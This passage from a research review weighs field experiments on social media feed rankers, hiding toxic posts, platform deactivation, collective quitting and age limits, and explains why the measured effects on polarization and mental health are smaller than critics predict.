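| Add News | −0.044 SD (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 SD | −0.38 | +0.19 |
| All five together | −0.027 SD (−0.051 to −0.003) | −0.038 SD | | |

Two rankers reduced polarization significantly, but the trial can't show that they worked better than the other three. All the intervals overlap. Jonathan Stray acknowledges in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that the team lacked the statistical power to tell the rankers apart.

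People's reported experience got slightly worse, mainly because of the Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankers. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into the feed, and Challenging Stereotypes removed posts to make room. Stray suggests that more news about the other side may be "kind of a downer", and notes that the team had no proper round of user testing. A company would normally refine a ranker before judging it, and refined versions of these first attempts might be more pleasant to use.

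### How much weight the pooled result can bear

The researchers had said in advance that their main analysis would combine all five rankers. This was sensible, since an effect of 0.03 SD is very hard to detect with 1,400 people per group. But the combined analysis tests only whether rankers that experts designed to reduce hostility do so on average, and doesn't identify which part of which ranker helped.

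All five estimates point toward less polarization, but they aren't independent evidence because the five rankers share one control group. If that group became more hostile by chance, all five rankers would look beneficial.

The pooled estimate has a p-value of about 0.02, but with ten preregistered outcomes, a strict correction for multiple testing would require 0.005. The 1.5-degree narrowing on the feeling thermometer is also uncertain, with an interval from a narrowing of about 3.0 degrees to a widening of 0.1. People also seem to have cooled toward their own party about as much as they warmed to the other one, though neither change was significant on its own. Still, the trial by Piccardi and colleagues makes the result more believable, because a different team using a different ranker had found a change in the same direction.

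The time-use figures need more caution. Stray and colleagues report that their rankers together cut daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.20, and raised use of X by 0.32. These figures match their supplement's estimates for the two bridging rankers alone to within 0.001 minutes. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives a rise on X of about 0.13 minutes. Most of the difference comes from Diverse Approval, which cut time on X by half a minute. The evidence still supports the claim that a platform can make its feed less hostile without reducing the time users spend there, but the result depends on the ranker and the platform.

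Many participants also stopped answering surveys. In the trial's registration, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the team expected to recruit about 15,000 people and receive up to 12,000 responses to the last survey. They recruited more people than planned, but many removed the extension within days.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Completed the first survey and installed the extension | 16,823 |
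| In the final sample, after keeping the extension for at least a week | 9,386 |
| Answered the survey just before the November election | 5,700 |
| Answered the survey in January 2025 | 3,739 |

People dropped out at almost the same rate with and without a new ranker, so dropout is unlikely to have caused the effect. But dropout made the estimates less precise, and people who keep unfamiliar software on their computer for months may not be typical.

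It also means the trial tested lasting effects less thoroughly than its six-month length suggests. About 60% of the follow-up answers came from the pre-election survey. By then the two bridging rankers had been running for around eight weeks, but the other three had been running on Facebook for only one to two weeks.

The most important limitation may be participants' low exposure to the new rankers. They averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in the browser with the extension, while just over half said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media overall. Because the new rankers did not order most of what participants saw, the measured effect probably understates what a platform could achieve by changing everyone's whole feed.

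Among people who had not used X in the two weeks before the trial, polarization fell by only 0.015 SD, which was not significant. X may have produced most of the effect, although the difference between this group and the full sample could be due to chance.

The trial found no benefit for wellbeing. The pooled estimate was −0.003 SD, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.03, which rules out all but a very small average improvement from changing this part of people's feeds. The estimate for news knowledge was less precise, at −0.024 SD with an interval from −0.11 to 0.07. Even Add News did not detectably improve knowledge, but each survey tested it with only five headlines, so the trial could easily have missed a modest gain.

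### Subscribing to news from the other side

The economist Ro'ee Levy had tried a simpler approach on Facebook, asking people to subscribe to news outlets whose politics differed from their own (*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, 2021). Facebook's ranking algorithm still determined how many of those outlets' posts people saw and where they appeared in the feed.

According to Stray and colleagues, Levy's experiment reduced polarization by 0.03 SD, or 0.96 degrees on the feeling thermometer. This is close to the 0.044 SD they found for Add News, which inserted the posts automatically instead of relying on people to subscribe.

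Stray and colleagues see a possibly replicable pattern in the three thermometer results of 0.96, 1.5 and 2.1 degrees. The numbers aren't directly comparable, because the figure from Piccardi and colleagues is for warmth toward the other party alone, while the figure from Stray and colleagues is for the gap between feelings toward the two parties. Exposure to opposing views can also increase polarization, as it did in a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail and others that Piccardi and colleagues cite.

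All three effects are smaller than the average of 5.4 degrees from one-off exercises designed to reduce polarization, such as conversations or quizzes. The effects of those exercises usually fade, whereas a platform could run a new ranker indefinitely. That is an advantage only if the ranker keeps working, and the survey evidence from after the election is too thin to show whether it does.

### Hiding toxic posts and losing engagement

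*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, an earlier field experiment by George Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Rafael Jiménez-Durán, Jesse McCrosky and Mateusz Stalinski, used an extension to hide toxic posts completely instead of moving them elsewhere in the feed. The extension hid posts within about 0.4 seconds, usually before they reached the visible part of the screen. As a result, people engaged less with the platforms and moved some of their time to other social media, though not to more toxic sites.

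This supports the claim that toxic posts increase engagement. If hiding rude posts lowers engagement, a ranker trained to predict engagement will tend to favour them, even if nobody at the company wants that.

The larger trial suggests that reducing toxicity doesn't always reduce engagement. The ranker that moved toxic posts down reduced time on Facebook but increased it on X. It also moved constructive posts up, which may have kept people interested, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of toxicity. A platform that removes rude posts may avoid losing engagement if it puts something better in their place.

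### Worse symptoms with a cleaner feed

In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) used a similar extension to test whether hiding toxic content improves mental health. The extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, Reddit and X with a toxicity score above 0.33, meaning that at least a third of raters would probably call them toxic. For half of the treated participants, it also hid content that portrayed people as inferior or outsiders. The researchers advertised the study only as a paid opportunity to improve one's social media experience.

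The researchers ran the experiment during the 2024 election campaign and again between May and September 2025. They surveyed people at the start and after six weeks, using standard questionnaires for symptoms of anxiety and depression. The filter cut toxic content from 7.75% of what people saw to 0.05%.

Symptoms got worse, with the combined index rising by 0.15 SD (p = 0.003, interval about 0.05 to 0.25). Anxiety rose by 0.7 points on a 21-point scale and depression by 1.0 point on a 27-point scale. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms on either scale rose by 12 percentage points, from about 31% in the whole sample at the start. In a later survey at twelve weeks, the estimated effect was still 0.13 SD, though less precise.

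Hiding posts could do harm for reasons unrelated to toxicity. It can break up conversations, and on Facebook the extension replaced each hidden comment with the words "Deleted comment", which might make people feel they were missing something. To test this, the researchers split the control group in two. The extension hid nothing for one half, and for the other it hid randomly chosen content, about as much as it hid for the treated groups.

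Hiding random posts did not worsen symptoms. It changed the symptom index by −0.08 SD compared with hiding nothing (interval about −0.24 to 0.08). This excludes a harm of 0.15 SD, so the general disruption of hiding posts is unlikely to explain the result. Hiding toxic content raised symptoms by 0.20 SD compared with random hiding.

For a platform deciding whether to filter toxic posts, however, the more useful comparison is with users whose feeds had nothing removed. The two estimates together imply an effect of roughly 0.12 SD relative to that group, somewhat below the headline figure. Of the 1,394 people who enrolled, 664 completed the six-week survey and used the extension enough to be included. If people dropped out evenly, each half of the control group had only about 120 to 135 members.

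### Loneliness as a possible explanation

The researchers suspect that hiding toxic posts made people lonelier. Readers can still learn what a friend is thinking about from that friend's rude post, and an argument shows them that other people are present and care about the same things. People who no longer see either in their feeds may feel more alone without knowing why.

Several results fit this explanation. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD, the largest change among the possible causes the researchers measured, while anger and fear of missing out did not change significantly. Symptoms worsened by 0.17 SD among people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD among those who mainly used X, but by only 0.01 SD among those who mainly used Reddit, where users gather around topics more than personal contacts. The harm was also larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from peers and fewer from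 public figures and organizations.

Politics may also have contributed. The effect was 0.19 SD for Democrats and 0.16 SD for Republicans, but 0.03 SD for independents. Toxic political posts that clearly took a side usually took the reader's. On Facebook, for example, 48% of the toxic political posts in partisans' feeds favoured their party and 11% favoured the other one, with the rest unclear. The filter therefore often hid posts that supported the reader's side, and people may feel isolated when they stop seeing others fight for their cause.

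The evidence for loneliness is still limited. The researchers added the question partway through the project, so the 0.34 SD estimate rests on 342 survey answers from the second round, from about 171 people who each answered twice. Including the first round, for which they had only later answers, lowers the estimate to 0.21 SD. The comparisons by platform, type of contact and party are also not randomized, because people chose their own friends and politics. Loneliness is a plausible channel, but no one has yet tested it, for example by hiding toxic posts from strangers for some people and toxic posts from friends for others.

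The main effect also seems large for such a modest change. Giving up Facebook improved people's wellbeing by 0.09 SD in 2018 and their mood by 0.06 SD in 2020. It would be surprising if hiding one item in thirteen, and only on a desktop computer, harmed people about twice as much as leaving Facebook helped them. The sample was small, so chance may have inflated the estimate, as it may have for the effect of turning on X's algorithm.

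### A conflict with the larger trial

In the trial by Stray and colleagues, the ranker that moved toxic posts down had almost no effect on wellbeing. The estimated improvement was 0.003 SD, with an interval from a decline of 0.05 SD to an improvement of 0.06 SD. If the two trials were measuring the same effect, a gap this wide between their estimates would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred.

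The two trials may have measured different things. Stray and colleagues asked how often people felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues asked about symptoms such as poor sleep, hopelessness and being unable to relax. People who report more of those good feelings usually report fewer of these symptoms, but a filter could affect one more than the other. The larger trial also had no question about loneliness.

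The treatments also differed. Users who kept scrolling could still find an argument that had been moved 15 places down the feed, but not one that had been hidden. If people suffer because they can no longer see what their friends and allies are saying, reordering should do less harm than hiding. The constructive posts that the ranker moved up might also have made up for part of the loss.

The smaller study may also have changed more of what its participants saw. They reported using social media for almost two hours a day, with more than half of their Facebook, Reddit and X use on a desktop. In the larger trial, the extension covered only those 8.5 minutes a day on average, so a real harm could have been too diluted to detect.

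The classifier is a less likely explanation, because both teams used Jigsaw's toxicity scores and three of the researchers worked on both trials. The brief fall in anger and sadness that Piccardi and colleagues observed doesn't settle the matter either, since people could feel calmer while scrolling past fewer insults and still become lonelier over six weeks.

A larger trial could resolve the conflict by randomly assigning people to feeds with toxic posts hidden, reordered or left untouched, and asking everyone the same questions about symptoms, wellbeing and loneliness. Until then, the 0.15 SD increase is a serious warning that needs replication, and a poor basis for abandoning moderation. The study measured only the people whose feeds the extension cleaned, not the people toxic posts insult or threaten. Its authors still favour moderation, and suggest that platforms could put a warning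 over toxic posts and let people choose whether to read them.

Neither trial found that seeing less toxic content made readers feel better over weeks or months. So if engagement ranking makes people unhappy, toxic posts are probably not the main reason.

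## Effects on whole communities

Nearly all of these experiments changed social media for scattered individuals whose friends kept using it as before. Critics such as Haidt worry more about what happens when a whole school or country uses these platforms.

### When one teenager quits and when everyone does

Suppose Alice, who is 15, quits Instagram for a month while all her friends stay. She gets some time back and stops comparing herself with photos of people she knows. But her friends plan their weekends in a group chat on the app, and when they meet they talk about posts she hasn't seen. If they all quit together, they have to plan some other way, so Alice isn't left out.

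Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, separates the effect of one person quitting from the effect of everyone quitting:

Individual effect = Alice's wellbeing if only she quits − her wellbeing if nobody quits

Community effect = Alice's wellbeing if everyone quits − her wellbeing if nobody quits

Here are invented scores out of 100 for Alice at two different schools:

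| | Nobody quits | Only Alice quits | Everyone quits | Individual effect | Community effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friends' use harms her | 60 | 61 | 68 | +1 | +8 |
| Friends' use helps her | 60 | 63 | 58 | +3 | −2 |

At the second school, Alice doesn't use Instagram but still hears about events because her friends see the announcements there and tell her, whereas nobody would hear about the events if everyone quit.

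A trial that randomizes individuals measures only how people's own use affects them. The friends of people in both groups are still on Instagram, so any harm or good from those friends' use cancels out of the comparison. Recruiting more people would make the estimate of the individual effect more precise but would not reveal the effect on the whole community.

Felton describes other ways friends' use could affect Alice. They might show her posts on their phones, or become anxious and make her anxious too. He expects these effects to make trials on individuals understate the benefit of everyone quitting, but also notes that widespread use may push companies to remove harmful content, which would help everyone.

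Spillovers can also distort a comparison when people in the two groups know each other. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026), which describes tests on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, gives the example of a new feature that leads people to share more videos. Some of those videos go to people in the control group, who become more active too, so the gap between the groups understates the feature's effect. The gap can also overstate an effect. If a ranker promotes some people's posts over everyone else's, those people will get more likes than the control group even if the total number of likes stays the same.

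For at least one outcome, voting, the indirect effect was much larger than the direct one. In an experiment on Facebook during a US election, some users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) report in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that this produced about 60,000 extra votes among those users and 280,000 more through their friends. They warn that in other cases people's reactions to each other could shrink an effect or reverse it. Voting is easy to copy, so this ratio can't be applied to mood or polarization.

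### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook's early history gives researchers a rare chance to compare whole communities. The site opened at Harvard in February 2004 and reached other colleges over the next two and a half years. Students needed an email address from a college Facebook had added, so each college got access all at once. By September 2005, the first 100 colleges averaged 86 Facebook users per 100 undergraduates.

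*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey from 2000 to 2008. It compared changes in mental health at colleges that had just got Facebook with changes at colleges that didn't have it yet. Suppose an index of poor mental health rises from 0.10 to 0.20 SD at a college that gets Facebook, and from 0 to 0.02 SD at one that doesn't. The estimated effect of Facebook is the difference between the two changes, 0.08 SD. This assumes that without Facebook, the index would also have risen by 0.02 SD at the first college.

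Facebook's arrival worsened mental health by an estimated 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues equate this to a 2-percentage-point rise in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%, and to about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The harm was larger for students who lived off campus or didn't belong to a fraternity or sorority. Students also changed their beliefs about how much their peers drank. Both findings fit the idea that Facebook made some students feel that everyone else had a better social life.

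Because the estimate covers everyone at a college, it includes any effect on students who never joined Facebook. The survey had no question about Facebook use, so the researchers couldn't separate that effect from the effect on users.

The main weakness is that Facebook did not choose colleges at random. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, points out that Facebook started with elite universities and reached many community colleges last. Students at the first colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect of Facebook. That gap alone would not bias the result, but it makes it harder to believe that mental health at the early and late colleges would have changed in parallel without Facebook.

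Leaving out either the first or the last group of colleges makes the result statistically insignificant. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 0.14. Braghieri and colleagues replied that excluding the first group could understate the average effect, because its students were more vulnerable and had the longest exposure. Eckles, who used to work for Facebook, answered that these students' greater vulnerability was also a reason to doubt the comparison. Both sides agreed that the two estimates might not really differ.

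Among students at the same college, those who had been there longer with access to Facebook showed more harm. This comparison doesn't require different colleges to follow parallel trends. The combined evidence makes some harm likely, but it is less secure than a randomized result.

Engagement ranking can't have caused this harm, because most colleges had Facebook by the end of 2005 and the site didn't introduce its news feed until September 2006. A social network can apparently make students unhappier just by letting them look at each other's profiles. Ranking may have added to the problem later, but this study can't measure by how much.

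The estimate also does not suggest that community effects are many times larger than individual ones. It is close to the improvements found when people left Facebook individually, which were 0.09 SD for wellbeing in 2018 and 0.06 SD for mood in 2020. However, the Facebook of 2005 was a much simpler site, and joining it may have a different effect from leaving it after years of use.

### The price of leaving together

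For *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues surveyed more than 1,000 American college students about TikTok and Instagram in the summer of 2023. They asked the students to put prices on leaving by themselves and on leaving together. As in the 2018 Facebook experiment, students had a reason to state their prices honestly because they might receive a real offer.

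The students put a price on a four-week break under three conditions. In the first, they would leave while everyone else stayed. In the second, they would leave after the researchers had offered to pay the other participating students at their university to do the same. In the third, all participating students, including the respondent, would leave together. The researchers said they would carry out this mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the university's students.

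| Average among current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Wanted $55 | Wanted $47 |
| Leaving after others had been asked to leave | Wanted $39 | Wanted $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |
| Users who put a negative value on the platform's presence | 60% | 46% |

The sign reverses because the first and third prices use different points of comparison. To see this, set the value of a campus without TikTok at zero. The average user would pay $24 to get there, so being on TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24. The same user wants $55 to leave alone, so being the only one without TikTok must be worth another $55 less:

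−$24 − $55 = −$79

A student who can't change what others do loses $24 by staying on TikTok and $79 by leaving, so the student stays. The equivalent losses for Instagram are $6 and $53. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people use a product they wish did not exist.

The idea helps explain why people in the 2018 experiment wanted large sums to leave Facebook even though they felt slightly better without it. Part of their price may have been compensation for being left out. If so, multiplying that price by the number of users, as the $31 billion estimate did, overstates what Facebook is worth to them.

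Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) report in *Product market traps in social media* that 83% of non-users of TikTok and 56% of non-users of Instagram would also pay something for a campus-wide break from the platform. Among users who wished they could all leave, 40% on TikTok and 76% on Instagram gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

The researchers asked the same questions about map apps to test whether students were just expressing a dislike of technology companies or of people staring at their phones. Students put a large positive value on having map apps, and only 5% preferred a world without them. A general dislike of apps is therefore an unlikely explanation. But map apps don't have social media's bad reputation, so some students may still have paid to register their disapproval of social media.

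The middle row of the table is harder to explain. Students still wanted $39 to leave TikTok if nearly everyone else had left, even though they would then have little to miss out on. Taken literally, the prices mean TikTok is worth $39 to someone who is almost alone on it and −$24 to someone who shares it with the whole campus. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy having something that others lack. Students may also have expected many classmates to refuse the money and stay.

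The answers also depended on the question. Although 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on its presence on campus, only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. For Instagram, 46% put a negative value on its presence and 57% said they would prefer a world without it. The first question concerned a month without the app on one campus and the second a world without it, but the gap for TikTok is still a reason not to treat 60% as the share of users who are trapped.

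The payments were also more hypothetical for the mass break than for leaving alone. Students thought, on average, that the Instagram version had about a 45% chance of going ahead. Those who thought it more likely were willing to pay more for it, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the result. But the prices reflect what students expected, and experience can change that. People who left Facebook in 2018 lowered the amount they asked for to stay off it by about 14% after trying it. To measure whether a campus would be happier after leaving together, researchers would need students to leave and then say how they feel.

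Evidence from people's behaviour suggests that users follow each other off a platform. When Brazil suspended X in 2024, people in other countries lost contact with the Brazilian accounts they followed. *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (2025) reports that users who had followed more than four such accounts were over 7% more likely to switch to another platform than users who hadn't followed any. This supports the idea that a platform's value depends on who else is there, but it can't show that users would rather the platform didn't exist.

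Bursztyn and colleagues conclude that governments should restrict design features, including those of algorithms, that make people afraid of missing out. Their experiment supports the concern about missing out, but it didn't vary any of those features. Switching Instagram to a chronological feed would not stop students from missing party invitations.

### How creators, journalists and politicians adapt

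Ranking could also affect a whole community by changing what people post. If a newspaper publishes more provocative stories because Facebook's ranking favours them, even readers who have never used Facebook will see more of them. A trial that switches some readers to a chronological feed would miss this change, just as Facebook's survey could not detect the effect of parties posting more attacks.

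A Facebook test of a small design change shows that creators respond to their audience and that ordinary trials can fail to detect this response. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a change to the reaction button next to the reply box on stories, which are posts that disappear after a day. When Facebook randomized individual viewers, it found no effect on creators. Each creator had viewers in both groups, so all creators got roughly the same mixture of reactions.

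Facebook then randomized clusters of connected users, so that most of a creator's viewers had the same design. In the clusters with the new design, 1.2% fewer creators received feedback, and the number of people posting stories each day fell by 0.25%. The effect was small, but the earlier trial, which randomized individual users, had not detected it. The test changed a button and measured how many people posted, so it is only indirect evidence about ranking and the tone of posts.

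The most specific evidence about how ranking affects tone is still in Facebook's internal documents, where European political parties said the 2018 change had led them to post more attacks. Jonah Peretti's complaint about BuzzFeed suggests similar pressure on publishers. Felton adds that outlets may publish more negative news if people share it more. None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison.

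A company could test whether ranking affects what local politicians and newspapers post by changing the ranking in randomly chosen regions and recording their posts afterwards. Facebook has already used geographic clusters in other experiments. National parties and newspapers would be harder to study, because they write for every region at once. Randomizing whole countries would solve that problem but leave few countries to compare.

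### Trials that treat groups together

In *An Overview of Social Media Experiments on Anxiety, Depression, and Well-Being* (2024), Haidt and Rausch wrote that they knew of no study that had asked a group of friends or a school to stay off social media for at least a month.

The polling company SMRC and Princeton University have since tried this with households in Indonesia. SMRC's *Efek Media Sosial Terhadap Kesehatan Mental* (2026) ("The effect of social media on mental health") describes the experiment, which ran between November 2025 and January 2026. Interviewers visited 6,206 randomly chosen homes in 30 cities and recruited 1,502 adults who used social media almost every day. They asked 399 to give it up alone for a month and 701 to do so together with any willing adults in their household. The other 402 carried on as usual. An app blocked social media on participants' phones, and 94%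 of participants completed the final survey.

SMRC concludes that social media harms mental health and that stopping use restores it. Felton describes the trial as suggestive evidence that each person benefits more when more people stop together.

There are reasons to be cautious about that result. Only about a third of the other household members stopped, so the trial tested a partial break, which may understate the effect of a complete one. But each relative who joined in also received 400,000 to 600,000 rupiah (roughly $24 to $36). A household with three participants therefore got three times as much money as a household with one, which might have lifted everyone's mood. A simple comparison between the two groups that gave up social media would also have a margin of error of about 0.13 SD, larger than the whole effect of leaving Facebook in 2018. Relatives may also matter less than friends,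 especially for young people.

The first large trial with schoolchildren is under way in Bradford, in the north of England, and is due to finish in May 2027. It has no results yet. According to its registry entry, ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026), researchers plan to recruit about 4,500 pupils aged 12 to 15 from 10 to 12 schools and randomize whole year groups within each school. Half of the year groups will install an app that limits social media to an hour a day and blocks it from 9 p.m. to 7 a.m. The rest will install a version that only records their use. After six weeks, the researchers will compare the groups' anxiety, with depression and wellbeing as secondary outcomes.

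This design addresses two problems with the Carleton experiments, because the app enforces the cap and most of a pupil's classmates may have the same cap. Some spillovers will remain, since a pupil in a restricted Year 9 may have a sister in an unrestricted Year 10, and friends at other schools will use social media as usual. Pupils will also know whether the app is limiting them, so their expectations could affect their answers.

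Randomizing year groups also makes the results less precise, because pupils in the same year share influences such as teachers and exams. With 4,500 independent pupils, the margin of error would be about 0.06 SD. If just 2% of the variation in anxiety lies between year groups, the margin with 33 year groups would be about 0.11 SD, though adjusting for pupils' anxiety at the start should narrow it. The trial could detect the large community effect that Haidt and Rausch expect, but it might not detect one as small as the individual effects in the deactivation experiments.

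The Bradford trial also won't restrict any pupils on their own, so it can't directly measure how much more pupils gain by cutting back together than alone. Researchers could measure this by varying the share of each year group that gets the cap. The 23-country trial by Rathje and colleagues will cover more people but is not designed to measure what happens when whole groups of friends cut back.

The British government's pilots covered 309 households for a month. ICTbusiness' *UK Teens See Wellbeing Benefits from Social Media Restrictions* reports better sleep and concentration among teenagers with a daily limit, an overnight curfew or no access to certain apps. But the pilots applied these restrictions to separate households, so they don't test a group effect either. Most of the teenagers' friends probably stayed online.

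### Age limits

Age limits come closer to what the critics propose, because they apply to nearly all of a child's friends at once. Australia became the first country to ban under-16s from social media in December 2025, as Briefly's *UK study to examine effects of restricting social media for children* notes. Indonesia has since restricted under-16s' access to platforms it considers high-risk. Mathai reports in *Indonesia blocks 4.8 million underage social media accounts* that platforms removed or deactivated more than 4.8 million suspected underage accounts in the first three months. That figure measures enforcement, but it doesn't show how many children opened new accounts or borrowed a parent's, or whether any of them felt better.

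The effect of such a law on mental health is hard to measure because the law starts everywhere in the country on the same day. Comparing 15-year-olds, who lose their accounts, with 16-year-olds, who keep them, could mislead because the 16-year-olds also lose contact with younger friends on the platform. The comparison will understate the benefit if this leads the 16-year-olds to use their phones less and feel better too, and overstate it if they become lonelier.

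Researchers can instead compare Australian teenagers with teenagers abroad. In one method, synthetic control, they construct a weighted average of several other countries that matched Australia's trend before the law, then check whether Australia departs from it afterwards. This comparison includes spillovers among Australian teenagers, but the effects of anything else that changed in Australia at the same time, such as school phone rules or mental health services, could be mistaken for effects of the ban.

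Felton notes that an age limit wouldn't remove every spillover, since older teenagers' use would still affect younger ones. He also considers these methods more credible for short-term effects than long-term ones, although an age limit might mainly benefit children who are now ten and would start using social media years later than they otherwise would. Like deactivation, an age limit can't isolate the effect of ranking.

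## Why measured effects are smaller than the theory predicts

Engagement ranking filled Twitter timelines with noticeably angrier tweets in 2023, yet few of the large trials moved people's mood or political attitudes by more than 0.1 SD. Either the trials underestimate the harm or the harm is small. Several features of the trials could cause an underestimate, and simple arithmetic shows roughly how much difference some of them could make:

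| Possible cause of an underestimate | Reported effect | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|
| X users didn't all keep to their assigned feed | 0.12 SD | 0.14 to 0.17 SD |
| People's survey answers about mood were noisy (Facebook, 2020) | 0.060 SD | 0.067 to 0.072 SD |
| The control group also took a week off (Facebook, 2020) | 0.060 SD | 0.072 SD |
| People moved to other apps (Facebook, 2020) | 0.060 SD | 0.10 to 0.25 SD |
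| New rankers worked only on desktop computers | 0.027 SD | Up to 0.29 SD |

Only the last two corrections are large, and other results contradict their upper ends.

### People who didn't follow their assignment

About 85% of participants in the X experiment said they had kept to their assigned feed. Dividing the 0.12 SD shift in opinions by 0.85 gives 0.14 SD for the people who complied, assuming nobody in the comparison group used the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues assume instead that anyone who lapsed was using the other feed. Then 85% of one group and 15% of the other used the algorithmic feed, a difference of 70 percentage points. Dividing 0.12 by 0.70 gives an effect of about 0.17 SD. The margin of error grows in the same proportion, so the correction doesn't make the evidence stronger.

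The 2020 deactivation results are already corrected for incomplete compliance. Allcott and colleagues measured compliance from Meta's records and in effect divided the Facebook estimate by 0.87 and the Instagram estimate by 0.89 to get the published effects of 0.060 and 0.041 SD.

Compliance mattered far more in the Carleton trials, where participants typically cut their use by 20 minutes a day, less than a seventh of what the researchers had asked for. Scaling up the results would multiply both the estimate and its random error by more than seven, so no correction can make up for the low compliance.

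### Time that moved to other apps

People who left Facebook in 2020 used its app for 37 fewer minutes a day, but their total app time fell by only 9 minutes. If every app did the same harm per minute, leaving Facebook would have removed only about a quarter of the harm from those 37 minutes. Removing all of it would improve mood by about 0.25 SD (the measured 0.060 SD × 37 ÷ 9), which is close to the average benefit of psychological treatment.

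However, that assumption is inconsistent with other results. People who left Instagram spent about as long on their phones as before, so their mood should not have changed, but it seems to have improved slightly. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's trial, which paid people to use six apps less, is a stronger test. Participants cut their use by 56 minutes a day and did not detectably switch to other phone apps. If wellbeing improved by 0.060 SD for every 9 minutes less use, theirs should have risen by about 0.37 SD, but it rose by 0.09 SD, with a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.17.

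The evidence better fits a milder assumption, that a minute on the replacement apps does half as much harm as a minute on Facebook. The 28 minutes that people moved to those apps then offset the benefit of giving up 14 of the 37 minutes on Facebook, and the corrected effect is 0.060 × 37 ÷ 23, or about 0.10 SD. That is close to the 0.09 SD from 2018, when people who left Facebook also reported using other social media less. Substitution could therefore hide a good part of the effect of leaving Facebook, but probably not three-quarters of it.

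### Rankers that reached only part of the feed

The new rankers that Stray and colleagues tested ordered what participants saw for about 8.5 minutes a day, because the extension didn't work on phones. Just over half of participants said they used social media for more than 90 minutes a day. If the effect grew in proportion to time, a ranker that covered 90 minutes would reduce polarization by 0.29 SD, or about 16 degrees on the feeling thermometer.

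Stray and colleagues are likely right that a platform could achieve a larger effect than they did, especially if creators began writing for the new ranker, but a tenfold increase is hard to believe. A doubling would be easier to reconcile with the other trials. Leaving Facebook for five weeks reduced affective polarization by an estimated 0.031 SD, and the confidence interval excluded reductions larger than 0.062 SD. The benefit of a better ranker also probably levels off, with the first few constructive posts of the day doing more than the fiftieth.

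### Control groups that also took a break

In the 2020 experiment, the control groups left Facebook or Instagram for one week and the treatment groups left for six. If each week away helps equally and the benefit lasts, the comparison captures five-sixths of the full effect, so the measured 0.060 SD implies a full effect of 0.072 SD. The correction would be large only if most of the benefit came in the first week and lasted through a month back on Facebook, which the experiment can't rule out.

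Facebook's emergency measures may also have shrunk the effects in its feed trials, but nobody can calculate by how much.

### Noisy answers and the wrong questions

Someone who answers a mood survey after a bad morning may seem less happy than they usually are. Such errors mostly cancel out when researchers average thousands of answers, so they don't shrink the difference between two groups in survey points. But they spread individual scores further apart, which increases the standard deviation and makes the same difference a smaller fraction of it.

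The correction depends on reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people:

True effect = measured effect ÷ √reliability

With a reliability of 0.7, an observed effect of 0.06 SD corresponds to 0.06 ÷ √0.7, or about 0.07 SD. Allcott and colleagues report a reliability of 0.79 for their Facebook mood index, which gives 0.067 SD. But 0.7 may be more realistic, because their figure measures how consistently people answered three questions in one sitting and so misses some of the noise from temporary moods, such as those caused by a bad morning. Noise would hide half of the effect only if reliability were 0.25, meaning that three-quarters of the variation in people's answers was random. Even after correcting for both noise and the control group's week off, the benefit of leaving Facebook is less than 0.09 SD.

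Measured effects can also be small because a study measures the wrong outcome. Paying people to cut down on social media improved their concentration more than their happiness, and seeing fewer hostile posts on X made people less angry only while they were scrolling. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties are too settled to shift in seven weeks, unlike opinions about the latest news. If so, trials that measure only general happiness or affective polarization will miss some real effects. Those effects are narrower than the harm critics usually describe, though. For example, Instagram might make someone sleep badly without making them less happy overall.

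### A few weeks against several years

Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare short deactivation trials to testing the language app Duolingo by asking long-time users to stop for a week. The users would still speak Spanish at the end, but that wouldn't show the app had taught them nothing. Beliefs and habits that people acquired over years on Facebook may likewise survive a few weeks away.

If this is the main reason for the small effects, starting to use a feed should change people more than stopping does. The X experiment supports this for political opinions, which shifted when the algorithm was turned on but not when it was turned off, perhaps because people kept following the accounts it had shown them. Neither change had a detectable effect on affective polarization. For mental health, the harm from Facebook's arrival at American colleges was only about 40% larger than the improvement from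 leaving it in 2020. This comparison is rough, but it doesn't suggest a large harm that remains after people quit.

Small effects might also add up over time, but most of the effect must fade or level off. Five weeks away from Facebook seemed to reduce affective polarization by 0.031 SD. If every five weeks of use added that much, polarization would rise by 0.32 SD a year, about fifteen times as fast as it has grown in the United States.

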